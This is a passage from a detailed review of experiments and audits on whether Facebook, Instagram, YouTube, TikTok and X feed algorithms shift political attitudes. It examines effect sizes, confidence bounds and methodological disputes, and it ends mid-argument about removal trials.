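People partly resisted the change. They saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to like, click on or comment on the ones that remained, and less likely to engage with any given post from the other side. Their time on Facebook did not change measurably, and they did not report using more like-minded media elsewhere. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.07 SD in that outside use, so substitution is a smaller problem here than in the deactivation trials.

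Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes in November and December, while the treatment was still running. They had chosen eight main outcomes in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD (range 0.001 to 0.111), which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. If the effect is real, it is the opposite of what the echo chamber theory predicts, because people who saw less from their own side became slightly more consistent in their support for it.

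The researchers describe these results as precise, and the estimates are tiny, but for the seven outcomes near zero they could confidently rule out only effects larger than about 0.1 SD. An effect of that size would equal nearly five years of the long-run growth in US affective polarization. The deactivation trial set a tighter limit of 0.04 SD on issue polarization and on trust in the election. The like-minded trial adds breadth, since none of its 272 planned subgroup estimates was significant, whether the researchers divided people by ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy or how much like-minded content they had seen before.

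Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Stars and Stripes (2023) that it would be too neat to conclude from the first papers that Facebook is not a huge problem. Wagner considered the papers good evidence that "there is not just one problem that is easy to solve".

### Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources

In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut what people saw in their feeds from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% on both platforms. They found no measurable effect on any preregistered outcome, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, polarization and trust in the media. This held even among people who had been seeing a lot of such content.

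The treatment removed only about 1% of the posts people saw, though. Rizoiu, in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), puts the figures at about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day and 12 of roughly 1,050 on Instagram.

The dose was small because most people saw little from these sources to begin with. They supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% on Instagram. Exposure was very uneven, however. About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23% of the total, received nearly 80% of all content from untrustworthy sources. A quick calculation gives a sense of the gap:

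(80 ÷ 23) ÷ (20 ÷ 77) ≈ 13

The average account in the exposed group received about 13 times as much as the average account outside it. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, untrustworthy sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

If false content changes opinions, the effect should be easiest to find in that 2.5%, but the trial is weakest there. If its participants resembled Facebook users in general, only about 400 of the 16,000 would belong to the most exposed 2.5%, or 200 in each group, and the simple formula gives a margin of about ±0.2 SD. The trial could therefore miss an effect of 5 points on an opinion scale with an SD of 25. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues probably set a lower threshold for "high exposure" and so had more people to compare, but the null result for heavy users is still weaker evidence than the one for everyone.

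The trial counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had twice caught it spreading falsehoods. Anything they missed counted as trustworthy. The partners published roughly 300 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020, and software applied verdicts like these to matching posts, about 180 million over the year. Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines without a fact-check label had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. COVID vaccines are the only subject for which researchers have measured this gap. If political content was even roughly similar, the trial left most of the misleading posts in place.

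Magdalena Wojcieszak, a co-author, gives a different explanation in University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*. She says most people are not very interested in politics and see little of it, while those who see a lot of misinformation already hold strong views and may look for material that supports them. That would explain why removing misinformation changes so little. Wojcieszak also says the project's research overall shows that changes to algorithms "do not influence" political opinions. This goes further than the paper's abstract, which says only that immediate effects on attitudes and beliefs are unlikely.

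### The dispute over emergency measures

While the trials were running, Meta changed Facebook's ordinary feed. Around the beginning of November 2020, it began introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The ordinary feed was the control condition in the chronological trial, so the trial partly compared the chronological feed with an emergency version of Facebook's algorithm rather than its everyday one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures.

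Their evidence comes from a separate Meta dataset on links that people shared on Facebook. They used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to classify more than a thousand news outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and counted how often users viewed links to each kind. The untrustworthy share of these views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 until early March 2021 than in the rest of the year they examined. They conclude that a considerable part of the 40.9% gap between the ranked and chronological feeds may have come from the temporary measures.

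How large a part? Set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100, so that the ranked feed stands at 59.1. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed by 24% throughout the trial, without touching the chronological one, the normal ranked feed would have stood at

59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

and the gap would have been 22% instead of 40.9%. But the trial began on 24 September, and only its last 51 of 91 days fell after the change. Allowing for that gives about 68, or a gap of 32%. On either calculation the ranked feed would still contain less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but Facebook's everyday algorithm would deserve a good deal less credit.

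The 24% figure is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites that users had shared at least 100 times, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with repeated offenses. Their study also compared one period with another, without random assignment, so Bagchi and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of Meta's changes from changes in what people were posting. They note that if election misinformation surged after the vote, the measures had a larger effect than 24%. Greater interest in mainstream news after the election could mean they had a smaller effect. This is hard for outsiders to resolve because Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures.

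In the original paper, Guess and colleagues did caution that their results might have been different if they had tested another alternative to Facebook's usual ranking. Bagchi and colleagues think this does not answer their objection, which is that the usual ranking itself changed partway through the trial. They seem to be right, because readers could not learn from the caveat that the ranking used for comparison was temporary.

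The dispute matters most for claims about misinformation, such as the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects users from it, and less for claims about attitudes. If the emergency measures left less misinformation than usual in the ranked feed, they widened the difference in misinformation between the two groups, and people's attitudes still did not respond. The critics point out that other results could also depend on the measures if exposure to misinformation goes along with exposure to partisan news. The trial also cannot establish how the normal algorithm would have affected attitudes in the weeks after the election, when it was not running.

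The problem is reversed in the trial on untrustworthy sources, where both groups had the cleaner feed and the researchers therefore had less to remove. If the 24% estimate is right, they might have removed four posts a day without the emergency measures, instead of three. That would have changed the feed more, but it would hardly have been a different experiment. The like-minded trial also had the measures in both groups, so its comparison is still fair, though it describes Facebook as it was that autumn. The trial on political ads ended on 3 November, just as the measures were starting.

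Bagchi and colleagues argue that in experiments of this kind, researchers can preregister their analysis, but platforms do not announce changes to their algorithms in advance. A company that knows it is being studied could make its feed look better during the study. Bagchi and colleagues do not show that Meta did this, but they argue that outsiders had no way to check.

### Removing political ads

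Political ads are meant to influence voters or raise money from them. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced all political ads with other ads for some users during the six weeks before the election. For another group, on Facebook, they removed only "list-targeted" ads, which campaigns aim using their own data, such as an uploaded list of supporters. The researchers had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped running political ads after voting ended.

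Users in the Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Half saw about nine or fewer, while the top 1% saw 175 or more. On Instagram the average was about six.

Most of the ads were not meant to win over undecided voters. Democrats and Republicans mainly saw ads from their own party, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential ads people saw on Facebook, 46% were for fundraising and 26% were for persuasion. The few ads that reached supporters of the other party were more often meant to persuade.

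Removing the ads had no significant effect on any of nine main outcomes. The intervals are among the narrowest in the project. They exclude effects larger than 0.043 SD on political knowledge, both kinds of polarization, participation and the perceived legitimacy of the election. For Trump favorability, they exclude effects larger than 0.024 SD, or about 0.6 points on a scale with an SD of 25.

Among people who lost only the list-targeted ads, the Trump vote rose by 0.027 on the scale from −1 to 1. This would be significant at the usual 5% level if it were the only test (*P* = 0.0069), but it is not after correction for multiple tests (*Q* = 0.158). Allcott and colleagues think it is probably due to chance. Removing all political ads, most of which were list-targeted, had no such effect. The change also appeared mainly among people who would have seen few ads anyway, and opinions of Trump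 did not change with it. The estimate is about as large as the vote estimate from the Facebook deactivation trial, but in the opposite direction. Estimates of this size can occur by chance even in very large samples.

### What 30 votes per $1,000 means

The attitude results make the ads look almost useless, but when the researchers then examined whether the campaigns got their money's worth, the results were much less negative.

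Allcott and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each party's supporters and counted votes for that party's candidate as gains. They did this because the average effect on the Trump vote can be close to zero even when ads work. If Democratic ads win votes for Biden among Democrats and Republican ads win votes for Trump among Republicans, removing both leaves the average roughly where it was. As on the earlier scale, switching candidates counts as two net votes.

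Across both parties, seeing the ads was worth 0.020 net votes per person to that person's own side, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. The next step is to work out what the ads cost. The average user saw about 55 more presidential ads for their own party than for the other, and at $25.10 per thousand views this comes to roughly $1.39. The upper limit is then

0.042 ÷ $1.39 ≈ 0.030 net votes per dollar

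or 30 per $1,000. The central estimate is 14 per $1,000, and the lower limit is about −1. For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier estimate that television ads cost $170 per vote, or about six votes per $1,000.

So the trial can rule out a return five times as good as television's, but it is compatible with ads that do nothing, do as well as television, or do several times better. The central estimate is more than twice the television figure, but it is too uncertain to rely on because the interval includes zero. The effect on donations is similarly uncertain. The interval allows for up to $2,208 in extra contributions per $1,000 of spending, in which case the ads could have more than paid for themselves even without winning any votes. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers conclude that the ads had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes but may still have been worth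 buying because they were so cheap.

The upper limit also depends on which ads count as presidential. A narrower definition, based on financial ties to the campaigns, lowers spending per person to $0.54 and so raises the limit to 77 votes per $1,000. The effect per person is the same in both calculations.

For a forecaster, two quite different numbers come out of the same trial. A campaign cares about the return on its own spending, which could be good. Anyone forecasting public opinion cares about what remains after the two sides' efforts cancel. Democrats made up 60% of the partisans in the sample. Taking the central estimates of 0.023 for Democrats and 0.013 for Republicans, the overall shift would be

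0.60 × 0.023 − 0.40 × 0.013 ≈ 0.009

towards Biden, less than half the average gain of 0.020 that each person's own party received. With equal numbers and equally effective ads, nothing would remain at all.

### How much politics there was to remove

Nyhan and colleagues also measured how political Facebook feeds were. For the median user, 6.9% of content was about politics and 6.7% was news. If 6.9% of the 267 posts a day in their control group were political, a typical participant saw about 18 political posts a day. About 10 of these would have come from like-minded sources, which supplied 55% of the median user's political content. The treatment cut views of like-minded sources by a little over a third, so as a rough estimate, only three or four of the 51 like-minded posts it removed each day would have been openly political. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because participants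 used Facebook more than most people and saw more like-minded political content.

The other trials were similar in scale. Removing political ads took away about three ads a day on average, and removing untrustworthy sources took away about three posts. Participants still had all their other sources of election news, so the treatments were modest as a share of all the politics people saw that autumn, even though the percentage changes were large. Content from like-minded sources fell by a third, content from untrustworthy sources fell by 70%, and political ads were removed entirely.

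This affects how far the results can stretch. A narrow interval limits the effect of the change that the researchers made, and a bigger change could have a bigger effect. Take the like-minded trial, assume that only the political posts matter, and assume that their effects simply add up. Over 91 days the treatment removed about 330 such posts, so the largest effect per post that the data allow is

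0.12 SD ÷ 330 ≈ 0.0004 SD

or about a hundredth of a point on an opinion scale with an SD of 25. That is tiny. Yet a feed with 30 extra political posts a day would deliver about 2,700 in the same period, and at the same rate they would add up to about 1 SD, an enormous effect. I.e., the trial cannot rule this out by itself. It is very unlikely all the same, because the best estimates are close to zero and people tire of repeated messages. The null results are strong evidence about modest changes to a feed and weak evidence about a feed full of politics.

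Some users saw far more of this content than average. A user in the top 1% for political ads saw 25 or more a day, and for millions of people untrustworthy sources supplied most of the political content they saw from pages and groups. In all three of these trials, the researchers looked for larger effects among heavily exposed users and found none on attitudes. In the ads trial, even the quarter of Facebook users who would have seen the most ads showed no significant change except in how much they engaged with political content. This is evidence against the idea that a small average effect masks large effects on a minority, although the very highest levels of exposure are hard to study with samples of this size.

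Nyhan and colleagues also suggest that adding content and removing it may not have equal and opposite effects. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content. Someone who has spent ten years among like-minded friends may have little left to learn from them, so seeing fewer of their posts for three months might change nothing, while a newcomer might still be open to influence. The researchers found no sign that effects differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against this, but they say that only longer trials or trials with new users could settle it. Of the five treatments, only the chronological feed increased political and untrustworthy content, and attitudes did not change there either. However, the increase was a side effect, and the people who received that feed were also spending less time on the platform.

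## YouTube audits and recommendation experiments

YouTube belongs to Google and had no part in the 2020 project with Meta. Most research on YouTube measures exposure, not opinion.

The research grew out of a 2018 accusation by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", because its recommendations seemed to lead from any topic to more extreme versions of it. YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2019 and claimed that people then spent half as much time watching "borderline" videos and harmful misinformation from its recommendations. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, still concluded that the system could "facilitate pathways to problematic content". The main studies below all describe YouTube after the 2019 change, and outsiders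 cannot rebuild the earlier version to test it.

### How an audit works

Outsiders cannot read the recommendation system's code, so they give it inputs and record its outputs. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes the "sock puppet" method, in which a script simulates a user. The script opens a fresh account or browser, watches a chosen set of videos so that YouTube can infer interests, and then saves every recommendation it gets. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran such bots on machines inside the country and used each bot only once, so that one run could not affect the next.

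Bots are cheap to run and easy to control, but they don't behave like people. Other researchers therefore ask volunteers to install a browser extension that logs which videos they open and which ones YouTube suggested. These logs show real behavior, but not what the same people would have watched without the suggestions. Researchers have tried to fill that gap with "counterfactual bots." Each bot copies a real person's viewing history, then follows only the recommendations, so that researchers can compare its viewing with what the person went on to watch.

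### How much extreme content YouTube recommended

The largest sock-puppet audit is by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained 100,000 bots, each on 100 videos from one of five political groups, from very left to very right. They then recorded each bot's homepage and had it follow the "up next" suggestion for 20 steps. To score a video, they looked at which well-known partisans were followed by the Twitter users who had shared it:

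slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

R is the number of very right accounts those users followed, and L is the number of very left accounts. If they followed 30 very right accounts and 10 very left ones, the video scores 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched the bots' political slant. The top homepage suggestion was very left for 58% of the very left bots and very right for 65.5% of the very right bots. The suggestions became only slightly more extreme along the way. The average slant of congenial videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left bots and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right bots.

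Haroon and colleagues also counted suggestions from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. Suggestions from these channels made up 1.2% of the total at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, yet 36% of the bots met at least one. These figures are compatible, because if 2% of suggestions are problematic and each step is an independent draw, the chance of meeting at least one in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A newspaper could accurately report either that at most 2.5% of suggestions were problematic or that more than a third of the bots met one.

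YouTube's suggestions matched the bots' politics more for bots on the right than for bots on the left, which the researchers took as a sign of right-wing bias. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) used six invented personas and came to the opposite conclusion in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. Such results probably depend a good deal on how researchers train the bots and score the videos.

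The best evidence on real users comes from Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They logged the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days. Alternative channels, of which Joe Rogan's is the most prominent, present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Extremist channels include those of white supremacists. About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel.

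Viewing was even more concentrated than exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views came from people who already subscribed to a channel of the same type, and about half came through links from outside YouTube.

Chen and colleagues also defined the "rabbit hole" strictly. A person had to follow a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, the video had to come from a more extreme type of channel than the one before it, and the person could not already subscribe to that channel or any other of its type. Only 3% of participants did this, and 1% ended up at an extremist channel. The researchers call these figures lower bounds, because they could not see viewing on phones and the people most at risk may have subscribed before 2019. One percent of YouTube's roughly 250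 million US users would still be 2.5 million people, though that projection rests on about a dozen participants.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked what the recommendations add to a person's own choices. From a panel of 87,988 Americans they picked 125 viewing histories, 93 of them with substantial far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three picked from YouTube's suggestions, taking the top one in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The difference measures the person's own preference:

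preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

People chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have picked for them. The estimated baseline gap was 0.029 (0.027 to 0.032) for the bot that took the top sidebar suggestion and 0.047 (0.045 to 0.050) for the one that used the homepage, on a scale with an SD of 0.08 across videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by another 0.002 or 0.003, so it would be roughly one SD wider for someone who had watched 30 of them. The gap was small for people with centrist histories.

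Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots with a far-right viewing history switch to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped suggesting far-right videos after the bots had watched about 30 moderate ones. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still suggested a few far-right videos after 90.

### Why the conclusions differ

These studies make different comparisons, so their findings on whether YouTube pushes people towards extreme content can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose far-right videos make up 30% of what a man picks for himself, 15% of what YouTube suggests to him and 1% of what it suggests to a newcomer. Haroon and colleagues would compare the 15% to the 1% and find that YouTube caters to his leanings. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would compare the 15% to the 30% and find that YouTube's suggestions are more moderate than his own choices. Chen and colleagues would look at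 what he clicked on and not count him as having fallen down a rabbit hole, because he already subscribes to several of the channels.

The studies also describe different viewers. Haroon's bots had watched 100 videos from a single political group and always accepted the next suggestion. In the panel used by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, only about 1% of viewing histories were mainly far-right. Definitions of problematic channels vary too. Haroon's list includes white nationalists, socialists and religious conservatives, and is several times as long as Chen's two lists combined.

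Counterfactual bots give the cleanest estimate of the recommendations' week-to-week effects, but the method takes a person's preferences as given. If YouTube's suggestions in 2017 gave someone a taste for far-right videos, the method attributes that taste to the person rather than to YouTube.

### What exposure figures leave out

Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not analyze attitudes, and no audit of bots can, because bots have none. In Chen's sample, 6% of people saw a video from an extremist channel. If those videos moved each viewer's opinion by 1 point, the average for the whole sample would move by 0.06 points. If they moved each viewer by 20 points, the average would move by 1.2 points. The browser logs are equally consistent with either effect. An audit that finds little extreme content is good evidence that few people see it, but forecasters cannot use it to estimate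 how strongly the content persuades those who do.

Chen and colleagues surveyed their participants and found that hostility towards women in 2018 strongly predicted viewing of alternative channels in 2020. Their model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on these channels for the least hostile people and 383 minutes for the most hostile. The 2020 viewing cannot have caused the 2018 answers, but earlier viewing might have. Hostility scores in 2018 and 2020 had a correlation of 0.79, which suggests that people mostly kept their places relative to one another. But the correlation would be just as high if everyone had become more hostile by the same amount.

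### A copy of YouTube with altered recommendations

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looks like YouTube, with real videos and real recommendations, so that they could control what people saw when measuring their opinions. They ran four experiments between 2021 and 2024, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 people in total.

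In the first three experiments, participants began with an assigned "seed" video and then chose four more, each time from a menu of four. Half of them saw balanced menus, with two videos on each side of the issue, and the other half saw slanted menus, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a liberal or conservative video chosen at random. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and right after it.

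The slanted menu hardly changed opinions. Liu and colleagues designed these experiments to detect shifts of 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale, and 10 of the 12 comparisons of policy opinion showed no significant effect. In the gun control experiment, the confidence interval for conservatives extended up to 4 points. Both exceptions came from the third experiment, which had the largest sample after exclusions. The slanted menu moved conservatives 3 points to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 5 points. The abstract's claim of "no detectable polarizing effects" is therefore slightly too strong.

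The treatment was also weaker than it sounds. The slanted menu raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, 12 percentage points is about half a video. If swapping half a video could shift opinion by as much as 4 points, swapping a whole one could shift it by about

4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 points

The experiment therefore gives a useful upper bound on the effect of a more slanted recommendation system in one sitting, but only a loose upper bound on how persuasive a video can be.

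The seed videos are more informative about persuasion. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted menus ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In each of the first three experiments, some seed effects were two or three times the smallest menu effect the researchers could reliably detect, so at least 4 points. With balanced menus, the seed video made no discernible difference. The seed comparison is also the closest match to the AI experiments, such as the one in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a shift of about 9 points. But those trials compare persuasion with no persuasion, while the seed comparison is between one side's videos and the other's. If both sides' videos are equally persuasive, each side accounts for only half of the difference.

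The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes directly. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinion, but the political direction of the videos again shifted moderates' opinions.

The main objection to these experiments is that 23 minutes is a short exposure. Liu and colleagues reply that the median exposure in comparable studies from the same journal was 101 seconds, and that even such brief treatments often change attitudes. This is a fair defense of the design, but it does not help forecast the effects of years of viewing, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects over months or years. They also could not tailor the recommendations to each person's history, and they chose two issues on which many Americans already have opinions.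 Industry funding may also concern some readers. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft, lists an unrestricted grant from Meta among several funding sources.

Yu and colleagues (2024) altered recommendations on YouTube itself to show frequent users more news. According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which uses the trial as a benchmark, the share of news in what people watched rose by 16 percentage points, or about one extra video per active day. Political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs and affective polarization did not change. These outcomes would not show a shift in average policy opinion, and a general increase in news would not obviously move people towards any particular side.

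### Short-video feeds

On TikTok, people do not pick the next video from a menu, so the recommendation system has more control over what they see. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports 323 completed bot runs in three states between April and November 2024. Each partisan bot watched up to 400 videos favoring one party and then spent six days on TikTok's main feed. Republican bots got about 11.8% more videos favoring their own party than Democratic bots got favoring theirs, and Democratic bots got about 7.5% more videos favoring the opposing party than Republican bots did. Differences in likes, views or follower counts did not explain the gap. The researchers could classify only videos with transcripts, about a quarter of the total, though these seemed representative of the rest.

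Two later audits complicate this result. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tracked 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour and found no evidence that TikTok was substantially suppressing either side's reach. However, it measured how many people each video reached, so there could still be a skew in what particular users see. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) tested 25 bots and found that watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok tailor its political recommendations, so any audit that trains bots by viewing alone should be treated with caution. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) found that chains of recommendations on YouTube Shorts drift away from their starting topic, and that the drift differs between political and general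 topics.

Experiments with short videos have found clearer effects on opinion. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) had more than 8,500 Americans use a copy of TikTok for four minutes. Videos by pro-China influencers made people view China more favorably, while videos from Chinese state media made them view it less favorably. Participants who could skip videos watched both kinds at about the same rate. An audit that only counted pro-China videos would not have detected that the two kinds had opposite effects.

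Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the longest of these experiments in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on YouTube, Instagram or TikTok from August to December 2024. The main results come from people who could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' nonpolitical content. These participants watched 11 to 15 videos per creator, or 55 to 75 in all.

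Around election time, the policy views of people who followed progressive creators were about 0.1 SD (2.5 points on a scale with an SD of 25) to the left of those of people paid to follow nonpolitical creators. Part of that gap arose because the nonpolitical group moved to the right, perhaps because it was spending more time on feeds where conservative content was doing well. The donations people chose to make in January are firmer evidence. Those who followed progressive creators favored liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than either the nonpolitical group or people who had received no encouragement.

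Chmel and colleagues changed whom people followed but not the recommendation system, so their results do not contradict the null results for slanted menus. They show that months of political content from one side can modestly shift average opinion in that direction. The shift was far smaller than it would have been if the immediate effects had simply added up. If each of 55 videos had moved people by half a point and nothing had faded, the total would have been more than 27 points.

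## Later experiments on X and other feeds that found effects

Chmel and colleagues gave people new political content, whereas most of the 2020 trials took something away from people who had used Facebook or Instagram for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did both on X in the summer of 2023, with different results for adding and taking away.

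### Switching X's algorithm on and off

At the time, X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" feed, which was the default, reordered those posts and mixed in others from accounts they did not follow. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them a few dollars to use it for about seven weeks. Because users could change the setting themselves, the researchers did not need X's cooperation.

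Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one. About half of each group had to switch feeds, which makes four groups to compare.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Kept algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
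| Call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right. The share who prioritized issues that Republicans care about, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points (0.7 to 8.7). The share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and the share with a positive view of Zelensky fell by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). On broader indexes of several questions each, the shifts were 0.11 SD for priorities, 0.08 SD for the investigations and 0.12 SD for the war in Ukraine. An index combining all these questions shifted by 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21), or about 3 points on a scale with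 an SD of 25.

Party loyalties did not detectably change. The effect on an index of partisanship and affective polarization was −0.004 SD, and the reported *P* value implies a margin of error of about 0.035 SD. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only how people felt about the two parties, they would have reported a precise null result, much as the 2020 teams did.

The algorithm changed the political balance of the feed only slightly. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Out of every 100 posts, conservative posts rose from 15 in the chronological feed to about 17 in the algorithmic one, and liberal posts rose from 32 to 33. The mix of sources changed more, with posts from news organizations falling from 27 to 11 and posts from political activists rising from about 21 to 27. People may therefore have moved to the right partly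 because they saw less ordinary news, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the extra conservative posts.

The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly affected, although the sample is too small to be sure. The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be conservative content in this time and place. If he is right, the same kind of algorithm could push opinion left elsewhere.

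### Why switching off did not undo the change

People who switched the algorithm off ended up with almost the same opinions as people who kept it on. The difference on the combined index was 0.017 SD, slightly to the right if anything (interval roughly −0.03 to 0.06). If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the difference would have been about −0.12.

It would be a mistake to infer an asymmetry merely because one result is significant and the other is not. But here the asymmetry itself passes a test. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero, and they actually add up to

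0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 SD

with a margin of about 0.095, calculated from the published *P* values.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts by conservative activists they do not yet follow, and some users start following them. Those activists then appear in the chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off does not remove them. To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm for the seven weeks and people who had never switched it on. The first group's feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, a difference of 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5).

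The table fits this account, because the three groups that had used the algorithm look alike and the group that had stayed chronological differs from them. Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right* raises the question of what a few years might do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The table bears on this too, since people who had been using the algorithm before the study began were no further to the right, on these measures, than people who had used it for seven weeks. If the groups are comparable, the effect levels off quickly. They may not be, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

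That self-selection is also the best alternative explanation for the asymmetry. Users who had picked the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not change the results, but it cannot correct for something like a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. If only users who had picked the chronological feed are open to influence, the effect applies to 24% of the sample and would average about 0.24 × 0.12 = 0.03 SD over all users.

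The explanation based on followed accounts also looks incomplete. Only 3.7% more people followed any conservative account after switching the algorithm on, while 7.4% more lacked a positive view of Zelensky. Even if every new follower had changed their mind about him, that would explain only half of the shift. The rest must have come from seeing the posts in the feed. If that part also persists after the algorithm is switched off, people must be keeping opinions they have already formed.

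The experiment did not test persistence directly, because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) therefore overstates the findings when it reports that the effects "are shown to persist" after people return to a chronological feed. The people who switched the algorithm off had started using it before the study, so the researchers had no measure of their opinions before they used it.

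All the positive results also share one comparison group, the roughly 600 people who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the final survey. If that group happened to be unusually liberal on these issues from the start, every comparison would be biased in the same direction. A *P* value of 0.004 for the combined index makes this unlikely, and adjusting for party affiliation made little difference, but a second experiment would be very useful.

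Dropout is a smaller worry. Participants left between the surveys at nearly the same rate in both assigned feeds (21.9% and 21.7%). People who had to change feeds left slightly more often, but the main conclusions held when the researchers calculated bounds for the possible bias. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

### What the asymmetry means for the 2020 trials

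The 2020 chronological-feed trial resembles the half of the X experiment that found nothing, since it took an algorithm away from people who were used to it. Suppose that a platform has moved opinion by some amount *E* over the years, and that a share *k* of this survives for as long as a removal trial lasts. The trial then measures only what fades:

measured effect of removal = (1 − *k*) × *E*

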